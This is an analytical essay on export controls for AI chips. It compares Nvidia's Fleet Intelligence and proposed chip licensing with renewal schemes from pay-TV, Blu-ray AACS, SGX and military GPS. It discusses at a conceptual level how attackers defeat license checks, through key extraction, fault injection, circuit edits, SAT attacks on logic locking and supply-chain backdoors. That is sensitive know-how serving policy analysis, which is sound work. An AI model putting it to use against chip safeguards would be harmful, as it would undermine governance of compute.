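Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that it will require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out computing for AI) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets them verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs at the time of the announcement. Nvidia will also continue to check in person that products are where they should be.

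The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on the computers that contain the GPUs. According to Nvidia's launch post, the agent collects measurements from each GPU, signed with credentials on the device. An Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and reports a pass or a fail. These checks run daily or on demand, but only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so Fleet Intelligence can monitor an H100 but can't verify it this way.

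The signed measurements show that a GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. Location seems to come from a separate estimate. TechInformed, citing Reuters, described a tool that estimates which country a chip is in from GPU data and the time taken to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

Fleet Intelligence cannot switch a chip off. When Nvidia first described the software, as an optional service, it said that the tool "cannot modify GPU configurations or underlying operations". If a provider removes the agent, the reports stop, which might prompt an audit, but the GPUs keep running. A system that failed closed would stop them. Nvidia is unlikely to add an off switch voluntarily, because it has argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs should not have kill switches.

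The Chip Security Act would not switch chips off either. An August 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required chips to have a location verification mechanism before export. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs approved a version of the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

That version seems to allow more reliance on paperwork. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) says that the required mechanisms could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. A legal attestation here appears to mean a formal statement by a company, which is much weaker than a report signed by a chip. The office expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. It also expects BIS to deny more export licenses. A denial could keep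 a company from receiving its next shipment but would not affect the chips it already has.

In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add the bill to the annual defense legislation. According to Newsroom America, it was still under consideration as part of that legislation in mid-November, so it had not become law by then.

Objections to the feasibility of the bill's tracking requirements have weakened. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called them "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them, though they never put this in writing.

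Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs and verification before a chip could connect. If the licenses had to be renewed, this would be much closer to an expiring license.

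## How pay television and Blu-ray used renewal to recover from breaks

Some consumer DRM was renewable from the start. Satellite broadcasters and the companies behind Blu-ray expected attackers to extract keys from their devices, so they planned ways to make stolen keys useless. Their recoveries depended on two conditions that a governed AI chip may not meet: pirates needed something that only the renewal supplied, and the renewal reached the pirates' devices.

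### Keys that change every ten seconds

A satellite sends the same signal to everyone beneath it, so a broadcaster has to scramble the picture and let only subscribers unscramble it. Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* (2020), a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, describes the usual equipment. A set-top box unscrambles the video, and a smart card, which contains a small computer, supplies the keys. A typical system has three layers:

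- The control word unscrambles the picture. It changes about every 10 seconds, according to TV Technology's *Conditional access systems*, so a month of one channel takes about 260,000 control words.
- The service key decrypts the control words, which the broadcaster sends in encrypted form along with the picture.
- Each card's own key decrypts the service key. An operator that bills by the month can change the service key every month and send the new one only to cards whose owners have paid.

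A card without the current service key can't produce control words, and the picture stays scrambled. Such a system fails closed.

Anderson writes that some early pay-TV systems could send only about ten control messages a second. Sending permission to each of five million subscribers would have taken 500,000 seconds, or nearly six days (Anderson says over a week). Instead of renewing permission, operators mostly sent stop orders to the cards of people who hadn't paid. Viewers responded with "blockers", which kept those orders from reaching the card. Kuhn's *Attacks on Pay-TV* shows one made for the cards of the British broadcaster BSkyB. A viewer with a blocker could cancel the subscription and keep watching, just as the owner of a hidden AI chip could ignore a remote kill command.

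The pay-television system Eurocrypt could efficiently exclude a stolen key. Its cards shared group keys, with one key for each half of the cards, one for each quarter, and so on down to a separate key for every card. Suppose there are eight cards and pirates have copied card 1. The operator sends a new master key encrypted for cards 5 to 8, then for cards 3 and 4, then for card 2. Every card except card 1 can decrypt one of these three messages. Ten million cards would need about 24 messages. The operator also has to replace the group keys that the copied card knew, which roughly doubles the number of messages, and Anderson puts the total at fewer than fifty.

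The operator must first find out which key the pirates have, and a pirate card may contain several.

### Replacing the card

Pay television operators put the keys on a removable card because they expected to replace it. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, noted that operators usually could not change a system to combat piracy if the card's functions were built into the decoder.

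Replacing cards was still expensive. A new card cost several dollars per subscriber, and most subscriptions brought in less than $20 a month, so operators didn't want to replace cards more than once a year. Pirates in the mid-1990s needed only months to copy each new card. By the middle of 1995, the main British satellite broadcaster, Sky, was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards.

Between replacements, operators bought pirate cards and looked for ways they differed from real ones. One of their better tricks was to broadcast a message that the card ran as a program. If a pirate card computed a different answer, even because of an accidental timing difference, it produced the wrong control words and the picture disappeared. Anderson advises waiting until a pirate has many customers before doing this, because the failure then damages the pirate's reputation with more people.

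The pay-TV industry eventually got ahead of the pirates by putting secret encryption algorithms into the card's circuits. An attacker then had to work out the function of thousands of logic gates, which only a handful of laboratories could do. Pay-TV companies hired many of those laboratories as consultants and took the main commercial pirates to court. One pirate, Chris Cary, had paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse engineer Sky's card. Sky's security consultants placed a spy in his Dublin sales office, and Sky brought a private prosecution that ended in his conviction.

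An issuer of AI chip licenses could use few of these methods against a foreign government, because it can't hire or prosecute that government's laboratories. It also couldn't send every owner a new chip each year, since a data-center GPU costs tens of thousands of dollars.

### DirecTV's "Black Sunday"

The American satellite broadcaster DirecTV supplied its H-series cards with receivers sold from late 1996 to early 1999. Pirates learned to reprogram the cards to receive every channel. The Department of Justice reported that hacked cards cost about $325 to $425 on the black market. Customs agents sold more than 3,500 of them in an undercover operation, and DirecTV shut those cards down remotely in July 1999.

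The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) reports that DirecTV could rewrite the software on its cards through the satellite signal. At first, it broadcast a program that searched for hacked code and damaged it. Pirates responded by making their hacked cards read-only.

DirecTV could also reprogram the receivers. It began sending a few bytes of data to every H card and set the receivers to reject any card without them. Pirates had to add the bytes by hand or make their cards writable again. By November 2000, DirecTV had made 63 of these updates, and the pirates had realized that the bytes were pieces of a program. They correctly predicted that the program would let DirecTV disable their cards permanently.

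DirecTV gave the command on Sunday, January 21, 2001, a week before the Super Bowl. The program wrote an endless loop into the write-once part of the card's memory. Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack* repeats an estimate that 100,000 cards failed that evening, or 98% of the pirates' capacity. That figure is uncertain, because The Register reported only thousands of hacked cards in circulation.

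The attack did not stop all piracy. Hacked versions of DirecTV's next card, the HU, were already on sale, and pirates who used a PC to imitate a card were reportedly unaffected. Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* later reported that dozens of websites were selling workarounds.

Even so, DirecTV had gotten pirates to install, piece by piece, software that they suspected would destroy their cards. Without it, their receivers would have shown them nothing. DirecTV sent commands to the receivers in the same signal that carried the television programs, so a pirate couldn't easily block the commands and still watch the programs.

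### One subscription for many receivers

Card sharing doesn't require hacking a card. One household pays for a subscription, and its genuine card produces a new control word every few seconds. Every receiver tuned to that channel uses the same control word, so a computer can send it over the internet to people who haven't paid. Control words in the standard European scrambling system are 64 bits long, so a day of control words for one channel takes up only about 70 kilobytes.

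Anderson calls the early versions a minor nuisance, because few viewers would buy or build an adapter to connect a PC to a set-top box. Always-on home internet connections later made sharing easier, as the consultancy Farncombe warned. Many operators responded by having the card encrypt each control word with a "pairing key" shared only with its own set-top box. But the box has to decrypt the control word before using it, and Rambus' *Protecting Pay TV with CryptoFirewall Security Cores* (2015) reports attacks that captured the decrypted word inside the box. Rambus was selling a secure circuit to prevent this, so it had a reason to emphasize the problem.

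Monthly renewal does not stop card sharing, because the subscriber has paid and the card is genuine. The operator has to find the subscriber who is sharing.

An AI chip license would be harder to share, because each of Petrie's licenses works on only one chip. The closest equivalent to sharing one is renting out a licensed chip over the internet.

### How Blu-ray revokes a player

Blu-ray discs use a system called AACS, as did the failed rival format HD DVD. Each player has a set of device keys, and each disc has a table of encrypted keys called a media key block. The player uses its device keys to obtain the media key from this block, and it needs the media key to decrypt the film.

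If a player's keys leak, the licensing body, AACS LA, can change the media key block on future discs so that those keys no longer produce the media key. The designers of CSS, the DVD encryption system, had planned something similar, but AACS could exclude a compromised player much more selectively.

According to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *AACS Cracked?*, revocation takes effect through new discs, so the owner of a hacked player can't avoid it by keeping the player offline and refusing updates. But the player can still decrypt every disc it could decrypt before, and films already decrypted stay decrypted.

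### The keys that leaked in 2007

The first test came in February 2007, within months of the first discs, when someone using the name Arnezami published a processing key, an intermediate value in the calculation of the media key. It worked on every disc then on sale because they all used the same set of processing keys. *AACS*, on Princeton's CITP Blog, points out that AACS LA could have used different sets on different discs. Arnezami would then have had to publish many keys, revealing more about which player they came from.

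| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2006 | Cracks for individual discs appear |
| February 2007 | The first player key appears online |
| April 2007 | AACS LA announces new keys for software players |
| May 17, 2007 | SlySoft's software copies the first discs that reject the leaked keys |
| May 22, 2007 | Those discs officially go on sale |

The new keys came in an online update, and AACS LA told owners of software players to install it. The new discs took longer. CITP Blog's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) explains that AACS LA had to give player manufacturers 90 days' notice before revoking their keys, so that they could update their products.

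Customers who got the new discs early confirmed that the leaked keys no longer worked. But SlySoft, an Antigua company that sold copying software, had apparently extracted a key from another player and kept it secret. It waited until AACS LA had revoked the known keys, then released an update that used the secret one. The new protection failed five days before the discs were due in shops.

AACS LA could identify SlySoft's key and revoke that too, but only after another 90 days. A reader commenting on the post described an efficient way to find the key. AACS LA could make a test disc that accepts only half of the player keys, see whether SlySoft's software can copy it, and repeat the test on whichever half contains the key. Ten discs would be enough to find one key among a thousand.

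CITP Blog's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* had argued that the value of renewal depends on how quickly attackers can extract keys from each new version, and guessed about three weeks. Suppose that each extraction takes 21 days and each revocation 90. In every cycle of 111 days, new discs would resist copying for 21 days:

21 / (21 + 90) ≈ 19%

Even those discs would stay protected only until attackers found the next key, which would decrypt every disc on sale. An attacker that already had a spare key, as SlySoft did, could reduce the 21 days to zero.

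### Renewal before anyone reports a leak

AACS LA could retire keys without waiting for a leak. *Proactive forced renewal of content protection implementations* (Ripley and Traw, 2008), an Intel patent, describes revoking keys periodically whether or not anyone has compromised them. Under AACS LA's *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022), a contract for manufacturers, any player that shares its device keys with other players must have a way to replace those keys regularly. AACS LA expires the old keys automatically, apparently after about 18 months.

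Key renewal resembles an expiring license and can inconvenience lawful owners in the same way. A player that doesn't receive its new keys in time can't play new discs until it gets an update. Users of Corel's WinDVD saw a warning that their AACS key would expire soon, and Corel told them to update it.

Scheduled renewal limits how long a stolen key works on new releases, even if nobody notices the theft. Renewal is less useful if attackers can get the replacement key the same way. CCC's *Full AACSess*, the summary of a hacker conference talk, describes a "cat-and-mouse game" in which people regularly extracted new keys from sources such as software updates and PS3 firmware, so an update meant to repair the system could also give attackers the next key.

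### The SGX.Fail experiment

For 4K Ultra HD discs, the industry introduced a stricter version, AACS2, and kept its specifications secret. To play these discs on a PC, a customer needed CyberLink's PowerDVD program and an Intel processor with Software Guard Extensions (SGX). SGX creates an "enclave", an isolated area where a program can store secrets that the computer's other software cannot read. The processor can also attest to a remote server that a program is running in a genuine enclave.

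Researchers had found several ways to attack SGX, and Intel had repeatedly issued fixes. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a 2022 paper also known as SGX.Fail, reported that PowerDVD still accepted computers without those fixes. The research team used an unpatched computer vulnerable to Foreshadow, an attack public since 2018, and extracted the keys its processor used to sign attestation reports.

With those keys, the team could run CyberLink's program outside an enclave and sign a false report that it was running inside one. The server that supplied AACS2 keys could not detect that the report was false, so it sent the keys. Anyone with the AACS2 keys could play the discs without SGX.

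CyberLink continued to trust unpatched computers partly because refusing them keys would have shut out many paying customers, and the researchers expected it to keep doing so. To fix SGX, customers had to update their BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, and many people find this difficult. For six common SGX flaws, computer makers typically took almost two months after disclosure to release an update, and some products never got one.

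Anyone who already had the AACS2 keys could keep using them on existing discs even if CyberLink had changed its mind. Lawful customers also can't play the discs on computers with 11th-generation or later Intel Core processors, because Intel removed SGX from them.

### Supplying a key or granting permission

Pay-TV control words and AI chip licenses both have to be renewed, but a control word is also the number that unscrambles the picture. A pirate who removes every check from a set-top box still gets a scrambled picture without the control word. Likewise, removing the checks from a Blu-ray player does not let it decrypt a disc without a working device key.

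An AI chip can do arithmetic without its license, because its multiplication circuits are complete when it leaves the factory and nothing in Petrie's example license goes into the calculation that trains a model. An attacker who makes the license check always succeed therefore has a fully working chip and never needs the issuer again, unless the designer finds a way to make the license supply something the computation requires.

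Military GPS uses the stronger kind of renewal in equipment that an enemy may capture. GPS satellites broadcast an encrypted signal for military receivers, and an operator has to load currently valid keys to use it, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Military Global Positioning System (GPS) Cryptokey Loading Compliance*. An enemy who captures a receiver may be able to use it while its keys remain valid, but once the keys change, altering the receiver's circuits won't reveal the new ones.

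Soldiers used to load keys into each GPS receiver by plugging in a device. The United States later began sending encrypted keys by satellite as well, which the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, described as over-the-air rekeying. The messages appear to travel in a small field of the public GPS signal, where anyone can record them but only authorized receivers can decrypt them.

*The Quiet Numbers Station* (Bentham's Gaze, 2026) reports a study of 24 million recordings of that field, made from 2007 to early 2026. The field's contents were almost indistinguishable from random data. Until 2011, a typical message stayed the same for about two and a half days. On May 26, 2011, all 31 active satellites switched to a placeholder within a few hours. For the next 11 years, the messages changed about once a day. The researchers couldn't read the messages, but they think this was daily key distribution.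 The pace slowed in 2022, and by early 2026 a message lasted 4.2 days.

The recordings don't show whether any government has defeated the system. An opponent who captured a receiver might extract the secrets it uses to decrypt its next keys, and the military would then have to exclude that receiver. But the opponent would still need a continuing supply of keys, unlike the owner of an unlocked AI chip.

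An issuer could also try withholding something else that owners need, such as software updates. Anderson argues that running unlicensed software became a "crazy" idea for companies after Microsoft began monthly security updates in 2003. Withholding updates would work less well against a government with its own programmers and an offline data center. PS3 owners wanted Sony's new games, but AI developers write their own training programs, which could run on old firmware for years.

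### Licensing only chips with current firmware

The second condition is that the update reaches devices that attackers control. DirecTV's updates came with the broadcast and AACS revocations came on the discs, so pirates received them along with the content they wanted. An AI chip can work in a sealed building without receiving anything from its manufacturer except licenses.

CNAS proposes using license renewal to get owners to update their chips' firmware. If someone reports a flaw in the license check, the manufacturer writes and signs a fixed version, and the issuer announces a date after which it will license only chips running that version. Owners install it, and each chip advances its rollback counter. A chip that still checks licenses but hasn't been updated stops working when its last license expires.

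If the fix takes 60 days, owners get 30 days to install it and licenses last a week, the last of these chips would stop after about:

60 + 30 + 7 = 97 days

That assumes nobody has stockpiled licenses. The result would be good by consumer standards, since some PS3 owners kept their old firmware for years. The forced update would also protect chips that an attacker had not yet unlocked, including any a smuggler hoped to buy later.

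The issuer has to know which firmware a chip is running, probably through attestation, but SGX.Fail showed that someone with a processor's attestation keys can sign false reports. The issuer could rely less on these reports by changing its signing key with each important firmware version. Old firmware would contain only the old public key, so it would reject the new licenses.

The operator of a renewal system also has to be willing to shut out owners who are slow to update. Intel was in a similar position in 2022, because its attestation service could reject computers without the latest SGX fixes. After two flaws became public on August 9, Intel planned to wait until March 2023 before rejecting unpatched computers, to give manufacturers and customers time to update. It later moved the date up to November 29 for some computers and to January 2023 for common servers and desktops.

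That delay affected Secret Network, a blockchain that promised private transactions. Every computer in the network kept a copy of the same master key in an SGX enclave. On October 4, 2022, three days after the SGX.Fail team contacted them, the developers stopped new computers from joining. But anyone who had joined with a vulnerable computer in the previous eight weeks had an encrypted copy of the master key and could extract the key later without contacting the network again. The SGX.Fail team extracted it, which would have let them read every private transaction since the network's current chain began. The developers estimated that 4% of the computers registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable.

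An unlocked AI chip would be in the same position as those computers. If its owner uses a flaw on day 10 to install firmware without the license check, the fix on day 60 and the deadline on day 90 make no difference, because the chip never requests another license. An attacker could therefore spend a 97-day recovery unlocking as many chips as possible, which would take little effort if every chip shared the same programming error, as in Rohlf's example.

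A government could also copy SlySoft and keep a second flaw in reserve, and it would have even less reason to reveal the first. DirecTV and AACS LA learned about many breaks because they could buy and examine the cards and software that pirates sold to the public. A secret AI project has no customers, so the issuer might not learn about the flaw, and if it didn't, it would have no reason to require an update.

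## Which attacks a renewal requirement makes temporary, and which stay permanent

Expiry stops an attacker only if they still need a valid license after the current one runs out, which depends on what the attack defeated.

| What the attack defeats | Example | Does expiry end the gain? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| One renewal | A false application | Yes, unless the next one also succeeds | The license runs out and the attacker needs another |
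| The freshness record | Restoring an old counter value | No | The chip accepts the same old license every time |
| The issuer's key | Theft of the private key | No, while the chip accepts that key | The attacker signs each renewal |
| The check on one chip | A change to its circuits | No, but only for that chip | The chip no longer needs a license |
| The check on every chip of a design | An error in the boot ROM | No | One method works on every chip, and a repair can't reach chips already unlocked |

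*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that refusing to renew a license effectively revokes it. This works only against someone who still has to get renewals from the issuer.

### Sixty renewals

As an illustration, suppose an issuer grants monthly licenses to chips that last five years, which makes 60 renewals. An attacker has a large number of chips and must defeat each renewal separately. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and one failure stops a chip for good, the share of chips still running at the end is:

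p^60

| Success rate per renewal | Chips still running after five years | Average use per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 55% | 45 months |
| 95% | 5% | 18 months |
| 90% | 0.2% | 9 months |

An attacker who succeeds 19 times out of 20 would therefore lose almost all the chips. But even at a 90% success rate, the average chip runs for nine months (last column), which may be long enough to train a large model.

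The model also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often wouldn't be. Suppose the issuer never questions 95% of the false applicants and always catches the other 5%. The success rate at the first renewal is still 95%, but after 60 renewals 95% of the chips are still running, instead of the 5% that would be if the attempts were independent. Repeated renewals keep reducing the number of running chips only if each one adds a new chance of failure, for example through an inspection or a fresh location test.

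The other assumption is that a failure is final, which might be true if the issuer blacklists the chip or the attack destroys it. But if the attacker can try again the next month, an attack that works 90% of the time keeps about 90% of the chips running in any given month, for as long as the attacker keeps trying.

If the attacker removes the license check instead, the number of renewals doesn't affect how many chips keep running. An attack that removes the check from 90% of the chips and ruins the rest leaves 90% running after five years.

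Some attacks fall between temporary and permanent, because they don't last but a machine can repeat them. Petrie and Aarne warn that a voltage disturbance during start-up can defeat secure boot on an unprotected chip, so that it accepts firmware the manufacturer never signed. The owner has to repeat the attack each time the chip restarts, as with the automated jailbreaks of phones and consoles. But the altered firmware doesn't check licenses, so the chip needs no renewals between restarts. If a data center restarted its chips every three months, each chip would need the attack 20 times in five years, however short the license period was. A failed attempt would usually require only another restart.

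### What it costs to repeat an attack

An attacker's costs come in two parts. Finding a flaw and developing a method costs a fixed amount, F, however many chips the attacker has. Applying the method to one chip costs a further amount, c. For N chips, a lasting bypass costs:

F + Nc

If the attacker must apply the method n times to every chip, the cost is:

F + Ncn

Renewal therefore multiplies only the cost of applying the attack and leaves the cost of finding it unchanged. Suppose that F is $50 million, and that the attacker wants to run 10,000 chips for 60 months:

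| Cost of each application (c) | Lasting bypass | Attack repeated 60 times |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $50.05 million | $53 million |
| $1,000 | $60 million | $650 million |
| $10,000 | $150 million | $6.05 billion |

If each application of a bypass costs $10,000, a project with the $1 billion budget that Petrie assumes could easily afford a lasting bypass but not one it had to repeat every month. If each application costs $5, which is closer to the cost of an automated attack, monthly repetition adds only about 6%.

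The worst case for the designer is a programming error common to every chip, as in Rohlf's example, because c is then close to zero and multiplying it by 60 still gives a number close to zero. The only help expiry offers against such an error is a chance to repair chips that nobody has unlocked yet.

Even that repair may be impossible if the check is built into the circuit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that flawed security features could require replacing millions of expensive chips. It also finds that makers of most high-performance chips appear to neglect important practices, such as having outside experts try to break the design.

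The attacker will also compare these costs with the price of a chip that needs no license. Rohlf argues that licensing offers no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it, because the adversary will get computing power in the easiest way available. If a chip of the same quality that needs no license costs $40,000, an attacker has no reason to spend $100,000 unlocking one that does.

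### Does an attacker have to beat every block?

The thousands of blocks in Petrie's 2025 design multiply the attacker's work in a different way. They require repetition across the chip, whereas renewal requires repetition over time. An attack may require either, both or neither:

| Attack | Repeat for each block? | Repeat for each renewal? |
|---|---|---|
| False application to the issuer | No | Yes |
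| Disturbance that makes a block accept a bad license | Yes | Yes |
| Edit to a block's circuit | Yes | No |
| License signed with a stolen key | No, beyond running a program | No, beyond running a program |

The blocks help most against circuit edits, which license expiry does nothing to stop. Unlocking 10,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each would require 10 million edits, so a project with $1 billion could spend no more than $100 per edit. Petrie adds that the smallest features of modern AI chips are finer than the most common editing tools can resolve. If the lock's transistors were placed beside the ones they control, a mistake during editing would also be likely to ruin the chip. Ansari agrees that even a government would find it economically implausible to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one.

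Petrie is inconsistent about how many blocks the attacker must defeat. The paper's introduction says "every single security block", but the description of the design says that the attacker would need to disable the majority. This makes an enormous difference. Suppose a chip has 1,000 blocks and an attack succeeds on each with 99% probability. The chance of beating all of them is:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

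That is about one chip in 23,000. If a majority of the blocks were enough, an attacker who succeeded on only 60% of them would unlock nearly every chip.

The answer probably depends on what the blocks control. Manufacturers already sell GPUs with some faulty cores switched off, so if a block controls part of one core, an attacker might be able to give up that core and use the rest. But the attacker can't avoid a block that controls a switch all the chip's data must pass through. The layout audits that Petrie proposes would bring the design closer to the claim about every block, but the auditors would also have to check whether the chip could still do useful work with some of its paths closed.

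Repeated renewals can make an attack much harder when the attacker must also beat every block. Suppose an attack succeeds on a block 99.99% of the time and any failure ruins the chip. An attacker who permanently edits 1,000 blocks would keep about 90% of the chips. An attacker who must disturb all 1,000 blocks again at each of 60 renewals would keep about 0.2%. In practice, many failed disturbances would do no damage, and the attacker could try again on the blocks where the attack failed. Petrie suggests making repeated attacks harder by having the blocks run their checks at random times, so that one disturbance can't catch them all, and by adding detectors that erase the allowance.

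### One flaw in all the blocks

All these calculations assume that beating one block doesn't help much with the next. If the blocks are copies of one design, they share every design error. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a small example in satellite catalog software. Two procedures were meant to check each other, but both used the same set of constants, so comparing their results could never reveal an error in those constants.

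A flaw shared by every block is most dangerous when an attacker can exploit it with an ordinary message. If exploiting it requires aiming a laser at each block, the attacker still has to do that thousands of times. But suppose an error in the signature check made every block accept a certain kind of invalid license. The chip's own controller, which normally delivers licenses, could then deliver invalid ones to all the blocks at every renewal and after every restart. The attacker would no longer have to defeat each block separately or start over at each renewal, and would have little extra work to do on each chip.

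Petrie's answer is to mix several kinds of block, including some that use different cryptography or none. Software engineers have studied whether separately designed systems fail independently. For the 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from the same specification. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million random tests.

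The programs were very reliable, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But they failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, even when they work alone.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. They traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Having three programs vote on each answer still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the possible trios never failed.

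These results carry over to chips only loosely. Three voting programs fail when two of them are wrong about the same input, whereas an attacker can send each kind of block a different message. The attacker would also search for errors deliberately instead of testing at random. But six of Knight and Leveson's programs had no failures. One sound kind of block is enough to keep the chip locked if an attacker must beat every block, but it would have to make up at least half of the blocks if beating a majority is enough.

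Mixing designs mainly raises F. If finding a usable flaw in one kind of block costs $50 million, finding flaws in three unrelated kinds costs $150 million. After that, every chip may again be nearly free to unlock. If the designers made related mistakes, the second and third flaws would cost less to find. Some of Petrie's blocks would also share parts, such as the circuit that supplies the high voltage for writing to antifuses, so one attack could affect several blocks.

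Someone in the supply chain could also undermine every kind of block at once. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from governments, because a backdoor added during design or manufacture would affect a whole production run. Petrie proposes taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips. If 1% of the chips had a backdoor, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The examiners would still have to recognize the backdoor among billions of transistors.

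### Keys for the links between chips

Someone who removes every check from a pay-TV box still needs the broadcaster's next control word. Some AI chip designs might work similarly, so that an owner who removed the license check would still need something from the issuer.

O'Gara and colleagues discuss encrypting all the data an AI chip sends to other chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results, so whoever distributed the decryption keys could limit how many chips work together. If the keys changed every month, the license could deliver the new ones. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt data sent over PCIe, its connection to the rest of the server. NVLink, Nvidia's faster connection between GPUs, would probably need similar circuits.

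The comparison with pay television is weak because a broadcaster scrambles the picture on its own equipment before sending it, whereas the owner of AI chips has both ends of the link. An attacker with full control of two chips can make them use an invented key, or no encryption at all. A chip could refuse any key that the issuer had not signed, but that would be another check for the attacker to remove.

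Link keys would still hinder an attacker who had unlocked only some of the chips, because the locked chips couldn't communicate with the unlocked ones. But the attacker may not need to unlock many. O'Gara and colleagues describe splitting the training among several permitted clusters, each working on its own share of the data. A few compromised chips could then act as bridges, carrying the combined results between clusters. If 10,000 chips were in 100 clusters and each cluster needed one bridge, the attacker would have to unlock 100 chips instead of 10,000. At $10,000 per chip, that would cost $1 million instead of $100 million.

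The owner could also send data through the server's main processor instead of the direct links. This would be slower, and designers could add delays to slow it further. But AI developers are learning to train with less communication. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained on separate groups of computers that synchronized only once every 38 minutes. O'Gara and colleagues expect such methods to weaken limits on cluster size more than they weaken ordinary licenses, which restrict each chip whether or not it communicates with others.

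### Circuits that need a key to compute correctly

Logic locking would make the chip's arithmetic depend on a secret key. The designer adds gates that combine the circuit's signals with bits of the key. One common type, an XOR gate, leaves a signal unchanged if the key bit is 0 and flips it if the bit is 1. The designer adjusts the surrounding circuit so that the results are correct only with the right key. An attacker who skipped a license check would then have a chip that ran but gave wrong answers.

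Logic locking was originally meant to protect a design during manufacture, when a dishonest factory might copy it, according to *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020). The factory makes the chips without knowing the key, and the designer loads it afterward. The owner of a governed chip is in a much better position to break the lock than such a factory, because the owner has licensed chips that already contain or receive the right key.

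Researchers have found several general weaknesses:

- **Comparison with a working chip.** A 128-bit key is far too long to guess. But someone who knows the circuit can choose inputs on which the possible keys give different results, and a working chip's answers then eliminate many wrong keys at once. If each answer eliminated half of them, 128 answers would be enough. This is the SAT attack, named after the type of logic problem its software solves. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) says that it showed the number of possible keys to be an inadequate measure of security. *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (2022), a tutorial, calls it a turning point, after which researchers kept proposing new defenses and new attacks.
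- **Reading the key while the chip runs.** The correct bits must reach the locked gates. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) warns that optical instruments made for finding faults in chips can observe them there. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* is less worried, because the wavelength of light limits how much detail the instruments can resolve, and designers can hide the key gates in a compact layout.
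- **A backdoor from the factory.** Jain, Zhou and Guin (2019), in *TAAL*, argue that a malicious addition to the circuit can defeat any lock with a key stored on the chip, even if the memory is tamper-proof.

A lock that resisted all three would still make a poor expiring license, because the circuit needs the same key every month. Someone who captured the key once could keep supplying it, even if the issuer encrypted it differently for each renewal and the chip erased it at the end of each license period. That would permanently unlock the chip, or the whole product line if all chips had the same key.

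*K-Gate Lock* (2025) observes that the main published key-recovery attacks assume a single fixed key, and proposes using several. This may make the keys harder to find, but they would still work after an attacker found them.

Other researchers have tried masks that change constantly. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (Tambe, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) examines one such scheme, STREAMLOCK. A secret 128-bit key starts a generator whose output changes every clock cycle and scrambles the circuit's results. With a wrong key, about half the output bits are wrong.

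The original version scrambled results only at the circuit's final outputs. An attacker who could see the design could take the correct answers from a point before the scrambling, without the key, however strong the generator was. Tambe and colleagues moved the scrambling to points inside the circuit where errors would spread furthest. In the largest of three standard test circuits, an attacker who didn't know those points would have more than 10^45 possible combinations to search. An attacker who did know them could still reconstruct the correct circuit, with extra work.

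Moving the scrambling did not by itself protect the key, because circuits with many outputs revealed too much of the generator's sequence in each cycle. Tambe and colleagues then limited the scheme to seven different bits per cycle, and their attack software ran out of time. This is encouraging, but only one kind of attack failed, within a time limit and on circuits far smaller than an AI chip.

It also doesn't solve the problem of expiry. The generator's output changes billions of times a second, but it all follows from the same starting key. An issuer could send a new starting key each month, but the chip would then need another freshness check to reject last month's key.

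### What missing renewals tell the issuer

A renewal requirement may help the issuer notice that a chip has been unlocked, because an unlocked chip no longer needs renewals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes chips that periodically "check in" to request extensions. If a chip that has renewed every month stops, the issuer has a reason to ask where it is. A permanent license gives no such warning, because the issuer expects no further requests after granting it.

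South Africa's state power company, Eskom, has used missing purchases in this way. Its prepaid customers buy codes, called tokens, to enter into their electricity meters. Eskom calls customers who have an active meter but haven't bought electricity recently "zero buyers". In November 2024 it finished moving its meters to a new set of keys, after which any meter without the update would reject new tokens.

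About 400,000 zero buyers became paying customers, according to Eskom (2024). About 1.7 million of the roughly seven million prepaid customers were still zero buyers, down from an average of 2.1 million over the previous year. Many of them had presumably bypassed their meters. The electricity minister, quoted in Soodyal's *Eskom urges 'zero buyers' to come forward*, said the change would not have affected such people "because after all they are bypassing". License expiry would likewise have no effect on chips that no longer check for a license, since the new keys mattered only to people who still needed tokens.

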